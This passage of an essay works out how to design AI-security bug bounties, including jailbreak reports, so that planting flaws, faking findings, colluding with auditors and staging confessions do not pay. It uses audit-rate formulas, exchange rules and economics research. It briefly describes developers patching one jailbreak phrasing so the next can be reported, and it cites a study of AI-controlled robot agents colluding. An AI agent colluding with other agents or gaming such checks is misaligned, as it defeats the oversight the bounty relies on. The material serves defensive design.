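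An engineer who plants a flaw is like someone who breeds rats, because he creates the danger the bounty was meant to remove. A developer can also imitate the catchers without creating a new flaw. If it blocks one phrasing of a jailbreak but leaves the underlying weakness, a friendly tester can report the next phrasing as another finding. Rewarding the developer for each finding then gives it a reason not to fix the weakness properly.

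### When someone else refunds the bounty

Suppose an outside fund refunds 50% of the bounties a developer pays, to encourage more testing. An honest developer that pays independent finders $100,000 gets $50,000 back, so it learns about some flaws at half the usual price.

A dishonest developer pays the $100,000 to a company that it secretly controls. The money never really leaves the group. Inventing the findings and preparing the paperwork costs $10,000, so after the $50,000 refund the developer is $40,000 better off. If the fund refunds a share $s$ of bounties totalling $B$, and the findings cost $c$ to manufacture, the gain is:

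$$\text{gain} = sB - c$$

Here, cheating is profitable at any refund rate above 10%. Cutting the rate from 50% to 25% would still leave the cheater with a $15,000 profit and would halve the support for honest developers.

The developer's salaried staff will find some flaws in their normal work, and the hidden company could report those, so the developer may not need to invent any. The flaws would be real and reproducible, and the cost might be close to zero. The fund would then pay half of an inflated price for work the developer had to do anyway.

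A go-between whom the developer doesn't control is less profitable. If he keeps a share $k$ of the bounties and returns the rest, the gain becomes:

$$\text{gain} = (s-k)B - c$$

If the finder keeps 30%, the developer gains only $10,000, and at 40% it breaks even. The fund should therefore watch especially for finders whom the developer owns or controls, since the developer can pay them without losing the money.

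If a fund refunded bounties in full, even an honest developer would have little reason to check a claim before paying it or to resist a finder who exaggerated a flaw's severity. The developer should always bear part of the cost, although it loses nothing by paying that share to a hidden affiliate.

### When the number of findings counts as diligence

A regulator can create the same incentive without paying anything. Suppose it exempts any developer that pays for at least 50 findings in a year from a $150,000 inspection. The developer in the invented scheme makes about 40 awards a year, so it is about ten short of the exemption.

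Friendly testers could report ten minor flaws that staff have deliberately left unfixed. At $500 for the reward and $500 in staff time per report, this would cost the developer $10,000 and save it $140,000 overall. Attracting ten additional genuine reports might cost $5,000 each, or $50,000 in total. That would also be worth paying to avoid the inspection, but the fake findings are $40,000 cheaper.

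This threshold has the same effect as a steep trading tier. The first 40 findings earn no exemption, but each of the next ten is worth $15,000 on average, even if it is trivial. After the fiftieth, the developer gains nothing more from the rule and could lose interest in further reports.

A count can be misleading even if everyone is honest. A developer with a carefully built model may receive few reports and fail the test, while one with a carelessly built model passes easily. Counting only reports of serious flaws would make padding harder, but it would also make the test even harder for a careful developer to pass.

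Kalshi has paid people to keep offers open, which is harder to fake than completed trades. Under its *August 2025 Volume and Liquidity Incentive Program* (2025), which has since expired, Kalshi checked the list of open offers once a second, at a random moment within that second, and gave more credit to larger offers and those closer to the best price. Any other trader could accept these offers at any time, so participants had to take a real risk to earn the reward.

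A regulator could similarly give a developer credit for keeping its bounty open to strangers. The developer would then have nothing to gain by inventing findings. The regulator would check that the developer publishes its prices, covers the important parts of its system and answers reports promptly. Since a developer could appear to do all this while ignoring outsiders, the regulator should sometimes send a test report without warning. An open offer doesn't prove that anyone has searched thoroughly, so the regulator would still need to test the red team's work directly, for example by planting weaknesses in a test copy of the system.

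### Which exchange rules suit a bounty

Ownership checks are the easiest to copy. Kalshi's 2024 rulebook defines a person's affiliates as anyone who directly or indirectly controls them, is controlled by them, or shares a controller with them. A fund could apply this definition to the developer and to whoever ultimately receives the bounty. This would catch the secretly owned company if the fund asked who owned it and checked the answer, but it would miss an engineer's friend who has no such tie to the developer.

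The CFTC has proposed stricter rules for trading firms that share an owner with an exchange. According to Willkie's *CFTC Proposes Comprehensive Conflicts of Interest Rules for Vertically Integrated Market Structures* (2026), such a firm couldn't trade on the exchange for its own account unless it met certain conditions. One is that the exchange would have to fill everyone else's orders at a given price before the firm's, even if the firm placed its order first.

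A bounty payer could adapt this for finders whose declared tie isn't serious enough to exclude them. If an independent finder reports the same flaw within, say, 30 days after the tied finder does, the independent finder would get the reward. This would make a tip-off less valuable, at least for flaws that other people are likely to find. It would also delay payment to honest finders with minor ties, so the payer should probably use it only for large awards.

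Netting means subtracting the money that comes back from the money that goes out. A fund that nets related accounts would treat the developer and its hidden company as one group. The group paid out $100,000 and received the same $100,000, so it has no net spending for the fund to refund.

Netting also helps when the colluding developers have no common owner. Suppose two developers agree to pay $100,000 each to the other's staff for worthless findings. Each could claim a $50,000 refund, and an ownership check would not detect the scheme. If the fund subtracts what each developer's staff received from the other, both refunds fall to zero. When two developers pay each other's staff, some of the findings may be real, so the fund should let the staff show that their work was genuine. Kalshi's combo rule, which gave no credit for trades between two participants, would deny the refunds even if the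 work was genuine.

Forfeiture suits bounties too, but losing only the refund is a weak penalty. In the $100,000 example, the developer spends $10,000 on fake findings for a chance at a $50,000 refund. With no other penalty, cheating remains profitable unless the fund catches the developer at least 80% of the time.

The fund also has to decide who should bear the loss when it discovers that a developer broke the rules. It should refuse the developer's refund but let an honest finder who didn't know keep her reward. Otherwise, finders would have to investigate the developer's finances before starting work.

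An exchange loses nothing by ignoring a self-made trade, because the trade is of no use to anyone else. The biggest difference with bounties is that a flaw reported by an insider or a hidden affiliate may be real, and an attacker could soon find it. The developer should accept the report and fix the flaw, as it would for any ineligible finder. The fund should also include the flaw in any list of known risks, because customers need to know about it regardless of who found it, but should not count it as an independent finding.

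## Setting audits, delayed payment and penalties so that cheating does not pay

A dishonest developer that risks only its refund will keep faking bounties unless the fund catches it most of the time. Much the same is true of a finder who risks only his reward. How much a payer needs to audit therefore depends on how much a cheat loses if caught.

### How often the payer has to catch a cheat

Suppose a cheat spends $c$ on producing a false finding and collects a reward of $B$ if nobody detects it. The payer detects it with probability $p$. He then gets no reward and also suffers a penalty $F$, such as a ban that costs him future rewards. His average gain is:

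$$(1-p)B - pF - c$$

Cheating doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which happens when:

$$p \ge \frac{B-c}{B+F}$$

In the invented scheme, a top-grade finding earns $30,000. If faking one costs $2,000 and the penalty is worth $70,000, the developer has to detect at least $28,000/$100,000, or 28%, of false findings to keep faking from being profitable.

An audit is a deeper check of an award that the judge has already approved. The auditor repeats the attack, traces where the flaw came from and questions the finder. If an audit catches 70% of planted flaws, the developer has to audit 40% of awards, which would catch 28% of planted flaws overall. That means auditing 16 of the 40 awards a year, which costs $24,000 at $1,500 per audit. The audits would pay for themselves if they prevented one false top-grade award a year.

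The developer should draw lots separately for each award to decide whether to audit it. If it instead stopped after the sixteenth audit, a cheat who filed late in the year might face no risk of an audit. It should also publish the audit rate, because a 40% rate won't deter someone who thinks it is 5%.

Smaller awards can be audited less often. With the same costs and penalty, a $10,000 award needs a detection rate of only 10%, which requires auditing about 14% of such awards.

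### When the reward rises and the penalty does not

If the top reward triples to $90,000 and nothing else changes, the required detection rate rises from 28% to 55%, so the developer would have to audit 79% of top-grade awards. To keep auditing only 40%, it would need a penalty of about $224,000.

Above a reward of $170,000, cheating would pay even if every award were audited, because the audits miss 30% of planted flaws. OpenAI's top reward, $100,000 before bonuses, is below this limit, but OpenAI would still have to audit about 82% of such awards if cheaters faced the same costs and penalty.

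The penalty also varies from person to person. A ban is a serious loss for a finder with a long record but means almost nothing to someone with a new account who never planned to file again. If the penalty is zero, auditing every award deters cheating only for rewards up to about $6,700. Identity checks help because they make a ban harder to escape and legal action more realistic. Some risk will remain, but a developer that turned newcomers away would lose real findings.

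Harsher penalties let the developer do fewer audits, but they don't reduce the average harm to honest finders. Suppose 2% of audits wrongly condemn an honest finder, who then loses the $30,000 reward and pays the $70,000 penalty. With a 40% audit rate, this risk costs each honest finder $800 on average. A $200,000 penalty would allow the developer to audit only about 17% of awards, but the average cost would still be $800, because fewer honest finders would be condemned but each would lose $230,000.

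### When an insider and an outsider share the reward

An engineer plants a flaw and her friend reports it. If the developer catches them, she loses a job worth $150,000 to her, while he loses perhaps $5,000 because he has no career as a finder to lose. Planting the flaw also costs her $2,000.

With an even split of the $30,000, she would refuse to take part if the chance of detection were above about 8%. But the friend risks much less, so he can offer her more. At a 10% chance of detection, she needs at least $18,900 to break even. That leaves him $11,100, which is still worth about $9,500 on average after allowing for the risk. The developer should therefore use the pair's combined penalty:

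$$p \ge \frac{B-c}{B+F_{\text{insider}}+F_{\text{outsider}}}$$

Here the required detection rate is about 15%, so auditing 22% of awards would be enough. Two people cheating together can be easier to deter than one because together they have more to lose.

This works only if the audit exposes both of them. If it exposes only the friend, the combined penalty is $5,000 and the required detection rate is 80%, which is more than an audit can achieve. An auditor who finds a planted flaw should therefore keep looking until she knows who planted it.

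The engineer also has to trust her friend, who receives the money and could keep it all. She can't sue him if he does. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that he will pay her, she needs a promise of about $23,600. If she thinks the chance is 60%, even the whole $30,000 would not be enough.

### Bribing the person who checks

The engineer's friend could also pay the auditor to keep quiet. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models this problem with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In one example, the worker makes parts, and the supervisor tests a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the supervisor gets a fixed wage and nobody can bribe him, he has no reason to lie. But if the worker can secretly share his pay with the supervisor, the supervisor reports fewer faults than he found, and the owner learns nothing from the report.

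This is an extreme case because the owner has no other evidence of quality. An owner who can eventually see how well the parts work can tie the supervisor's pay to that. A developer could similarly give an auditor less work in future if flaws she cleared are later found to have been planted.

A bribe can be a job instead of money. Tirole gives the example of defence contractors who hire the officials they used to deal with. The hiring is public, but the contractor can always say that it hired the official for their talent. A security firm that hires a former bounty judge could give the same explanation.

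Such favours depend on trust, which is easier to build over a long relationship. Tirole uses this to explain why organisations rotate supervisors, hire outside consultants and rely on rules that leave supervisors little discretion. For a bounty, this means changing auditors regularly and fixing the number of trials before a test begins, so that an auditor can't choose which results count and has less to sell.

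A higher penalty for the cheat can make bribery worse. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) points out that it increases the bribe a manager is willing to pay an auditor. In the invented scheme, a cheat facing exposure would lose the $30,000 reward and owe the $70,000 penalty, so he would pay the auditor, who earns $1,500 for the job, up to $100,000 for silence. With a $200,000 penalty, he would pay up to $230,000.

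In the same model, inside auditors cost nothing but may collude, while outside auditors are expensive and honest. The best contract may then use outside auditors to check a random sample. But the honesty of outside auditors is an assumption of the model, and a developer can't take it for granted.

*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) drops that assumption and has two corruptible auditors check the same person. If their reports differ, the one who told the truth can prove it and gets a reward, while the other gets a penalty. Both tell the truth if the penalty is at least as large as the bribe and the reward is larger than the bribe.

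The cheat in the invented scheme now has to bribe both auditors, so he can offer each at most $50,000. The developer would need a penalty of at least $50,000 for an auditor who lies, and a reward of slightly more than $50,000 for one who exposes a colleague. The developer would rarely pay this reward if the threat worked. However, the model assumes that auditors always discover the truth, can't frame anyone and don't talk to each other. The last assumption is doubtful in AI security, where people with the right skills often know one another.

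Using two auditors every time doubles the cost. Sending a second one only occasionally is cheaper, but in the model this fails to deter bribery if the auditors always know who came first or never know. It works if the second auditor is sometimes told that he is second and the cheat doesn't know when. A second auditor who knows that a colleague has already taken a bribe can earn the reward for exposing it, so he demands more than the cheat can afford. The risk of meeting such an auditor makes it unprofitable to bribe the first one.

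Tolerating a little bribery may be cheaper than preventing all of it. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996), Kofman and Lawarree note that preventing all bribery is expensive because the employer has to reward honest auditors too. If 5% of the developer's auditors would take a bribe, and a cheat can't choose his auditor, the developer can compensate by auditing 42% of awards instead of 40%, which adds about one audit a year, costing $1,500.

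An auditor can also be paid not to look for problems. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this form of collusion from falsifying a result. The auditor could then truthfully say that she found nothing wrong, so the developer should ask for the logs of every test she ran as well as her conclusion.

### Why a payment formula is not enough

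A payer might try to avoid outside checks by paying people when their reports agree. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) examines this idea for product reviews, where the payer can't test the product.

In their example, customers rate a plumber. A customer whose report matches another customer's gets $1.54 if both reported good service and $2.62 if both reported bad service. She gets nothing if the reports differ. The amounts reflect how common good plumbers are, so a customer who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. After good service, her expected payment is $1.34 if she tells the truth and $0.34 if she lies.

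But if all the customers agree to report bad service whatever happens, each gets $2.62 every time. Jurca and Faltings can prevent this by comparing at least four reports and paying well only when all but one of the others agree with a report, so that unanimous reports earn very little.

This solution works only if colluders can't compensate one another. If everyone can collude and make side payments, no payment rule can ensure honest reports. The group sends whichever reports pay the most, true or false, and compensates any member who would otherwise lose money. One person who controls every account can do the same without side payments.

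In a version with four reports and no side payments, one honest outsider makes honesty the only stable choice for the other three reporters. But the payer can't tell which reporter is honest, or be sure that any of them is.

The same limit applies to a bounty if the finder, triager and judge all collude. Making their pay depend on one another's reports won't help. The developer needs evidence that none of the three controls, such as access logs they can't edit or a test by an auditor they didn't choose. The surprise rechecks in Gujarat provided this kind of evidence. A bounty payer can get it more easily than a review site can, because the payer can run the attack itself.

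### Holdbacks and clawbacks

The basic condition assumes that a cheat loses the whole reward when the payer catches him. If he has already received and spent the money, he loses only the penalty. When the payer can keep or recover a share $h$ of the reward, the condition becomes:

$$p \ge \frac{B-c}{hB+F}$$

| Share of reward the payer can keep or recover | Detection rate needed | Top-grade awards to audit |
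|---|---|---|
| All | 28% | 40% |
| Half | 33% | 47% |
| None | 40% | 57% |

With a holdback, the payer withholds part of the reward for a fixed period and keeps it if they find abuse. In this example, holding back half of each award lets the developer audit 47% of awards instead of 57%, which saves about $150 per award.

The holdback costs an honest finder much more than that. If she needs the money now and borrows the missing $15,000 for six months on a credit card at 24% a year, she pays $1,800 in interest. Even a finder who doesn't need the money yet loses the $300 it would have earned in a savings account at 4%. The developer could pay interest on the holdback, but that won't help a finder who needs the money now for rent.

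It is better to finish the audit before paying. The developer then keeps the entire reward if it discovers cheating. It pays unaudited awards at once and holds audited ones for perhaps ten working days.

Some cheating comes to light only later. HackerOne, for example, learned about its dishonest employee from a customer eleven weeks after the employee started. A holdback can help if a specific issue is unresolved, such as a missing access log, but a routine holdback burdens honest finders too much. Holding back a quarter of the award for 90 days seems a reasonable limit.

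A clawback clause requires a finder to return money she has already received. It doesn't delay payment, so it is easier on someone who needs cash. But the developer may struggle to recover $30,000 from someone who has spent it or lives in another country, and suing could cost more than the reward. If the developer expects to recover only 30% on average, it has to audit about 51% of awards.

A clawback clause also makes an honest finder's income less certain. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the developer will wrongly demand $30,000 back, the clause costs her $300 on average, and the demand could arrive after she has spent the money. The clause should expire after a year and apply only if the finder planted the flaw, copied someone else's finding or hid a conflict of interest. The developer should not be able to reclaim the money because it later changes its mind about how serious the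 flaw was. Someone outside the developer should decide whether it can demand repayment.

### Rewarding the first colluder to confess

The engineer's friend expects to make about $9,500 from their scheme. If the developer offers $10,000 and immunity to the first colluder who confesses, the friend does slightly better by turning her in. She knows this, so the offer may stop her from approaching him. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) describes an earlier model in which such rewards, funded by fines on the other participants, deter collusion by creating distrust.

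Laboratory experiments on cartels, in which companies secretly agree to keep prices high, give this idea some support. *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* found that letting participants escape fines by confessing deterred some cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. When participants could earn a reward for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level. An earlier version of the study, *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Spagnolo, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2009), found that participants systematically reported cartels when there was a reward.

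Friends who plant a flaw can talk freely, though, and may trust each other more than strangers in a laboratory do. *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence* (Brisset and Peterlé, 2025) notes that the benefits of leniency are less clear in experiments that allow unrestricted communication. These experiments also concern prices, so they can't show what size of reward would work for a bounty.

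Rewards can also lead to staged confessions, even if the developer never pays the person who proposed the scheme. Two people with new accounts could agree on who will take the blame and split the $10,000 reward. The accused would lose only a worthless account. An engineer with a $150,000 job has much more to lose, unless she has already decided to resign. The developer should keep the reward below what the accused person will lose. The bounty it refuses to pay for the fake finding doesn't count as a loss, because the pair had no right to it.

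The earlier version of the cartel experiment also tested denying leniency to the ringleader. Deterrence didn't change, but prices rose. Refusing to reward the proposer may therefore do some harm, but paying them would make staging much easier.

False accusations are a separate danger. If an invented accusation would earn $10,000 and has a 10% chance of succeeding, it is worth trying unless the penalty for failure is above about $1,100. At a 30% chance, the penalty has to be above about $4,300. A finder may also accuse a rival to get a larger share of a contest pool, even without a reward for the accusation.

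Buccirossi and colleagues argue that false reports have not been a major problem in several US whistleblower programmes, but those programmes are backed by courts and perjury laws. In their model, rewards work only if the penalties for lying are severe enough and the judgments accurate enough. If accusations succeed too easily, people make them whether or not anyone has cheated, and staying honest no longer gives much protection against being accused. A developer's own panel is less reliable than a court, so it should pay only for evidence it can check, such as messages sent before the flaw appeared.

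Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, designed a similar scheme for groups of AI-controlled robots. Each robot's software agent puts down a deposit when it joins. The first agent to make a valid report of collusion receives the deposits of the others involved. To make a report, an agent must put down another deposit, which it loses if the report is false. Agents get nothing for reporting after the damage is done, so they can't profit from colluding and then profit again from reporting it.

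Colluders can respond by demanding deposits from one another that anyone who confesses would lose. Liu and colleagues try to prevent this by hiding who made the report. But in a scheme with only two people, the engineer would know at once that her friend had confessed.

For a bounty, the developer could reward a confession only if it comes before the developer has paid for the finding. Someone who confesses later could return his share and keep his immunity, but would get no reward. The immunity would still give him a reason to tell the developer about a flaw that puts users at risk.

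A false accusation can delay an honest finder's payment. Borrowing $30,000 for two weeks at the credit card rate would cost her about $280, but missing a rent payment could be much more serious. The developer should freeze a payment only if the accuser has supplied evidence, and for no more than ten working days unless that evidence holds up.

### Warning signs in the payment records

Random audits treat every award of the same size alike. The developer can add a few targeted audits based on unusual patterns in its payment records, though each pattern can have an innocent explanation.

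| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A few people collect most of the money | Few people have the skill, and those who do find several flaws | Do their test-account logs show real searches? |
| Finders report flaws within days of their introduction | Finders use AI tools to scan every new release | Who made the change, and did anyone else report the flaw? |
| Several finders have ties to one of the developer's teams | Specialists in a small field study and work together | Are the flaws in that team's code, or in files it could open? |
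| Two finders share a bank account or address | They are a couple or housemates, or one has no account of their own | Can each explain the arrangement and pass an identity check? |

Suppose each sign appears in 10% of honest awards, independently of the others. Among 40 honest awards, about 14 would show at least one sign, but only about two would show two or more. The developer could therefore audit every award with at least two signs. In practice the signs often occur together, for example when a couple share a bank account and used to work with the same team, so two signs are a reason to audit an award but not proof of cheating.

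Targeted audits can't replace random ones, because an engineer who knows what triggers them can tell her friend to wait two months before reporting the flaw and to use his own bank account. The records also won't show cash, favours or a promised job.

### A year's schedule and budget

Suppose 20 of the 40 awards in the invented scheme are $30,000 each and the other 20 are $10,000 each. The developer could spend its $1,000,000 pool as follows.

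| Item | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 awards | On approval, or after the audit | $800,000 |
| About 8 random audits of top-grade awards (40% chance each) | Before payment | $12,000 |
| About 3 random audits of lesser awards (15% chance each) | Before payment | $4,500 |
| Up to 5 audits of awards with two or more warning signs | Before payment | $7,500 |
| Reserve for 6 more audits | If the random draws select more awards than expected | $9,000 |
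| Second auditor for 4 audited awards | One each quarter | $6,000 |
| 10 staged cases to test the auditors | Five in March, five in September | $15,000 |
| Outside judge's review of 40 refused reports | Ten each quarter | $20,000 |
| One confession reward | If needed | $10,000 |
| **Total** | | **$884,000** |

The first three kinds of audit still total 16 audits and $24,000, as in the original plan, but this plan concentrates them on the larger and more suspicious awards. All the checks together cost $84,000, or 8.4% of the pool. The remaining $116,000 would pay for five research grants of $20,000 each, with $16,000 left over.

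In January, the developer publishes the audit rates and penalties, and an outside body appoints the auditors for one year. Each time the judge approves an award, someone who doesn't work with the judge draws lots to decide whether to audit it and checks the payment records for warning signs. At the end of each quarter, the same person looks for patterns across all the awards so far, such as one judge who keeps approving awards to the same finder. In December, the developer recalculates the audit rates using what it has learned.

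The developer knows what it pays for a finding and can get a quote for an audit. It has to guess how much it costs to fake a flaw, how much a cheat would lose from the penalty, and what share of planted flaws an audit catches. The next table changes these three guesses one at a time.

| Assumption | Top-grade awards to audit |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 40% |
| Faking a flaw costs nothing | 43% |
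| Faking a flaw costs $10,000 | 29% |
| Penalty is worth $30,000 | 67% |
| Penalty is worth $150,000 | 22% |
| An audit catches 50% of planted flaws | 56% |
| An audit catches 90% of planted flaws | 31% |

The penalty matters a great deal, and the developer can estimate part of it from what banned finders used to earn each year. It can estimate the auditors' success rate from the staged cases, in which staff plant flaws in a test copy and file reports that look real. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. If the auditors catch seven, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the right audit rate could be from 30% to 80%. Developers could get a better estimate by sharing their results.

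Until then, auditing too much is safer than auditing too little. Raising the audit rate for top-grade awards from 40% to 80% would add eight audits a year at a total cost of $12,000, less than half the cost of one false finding.
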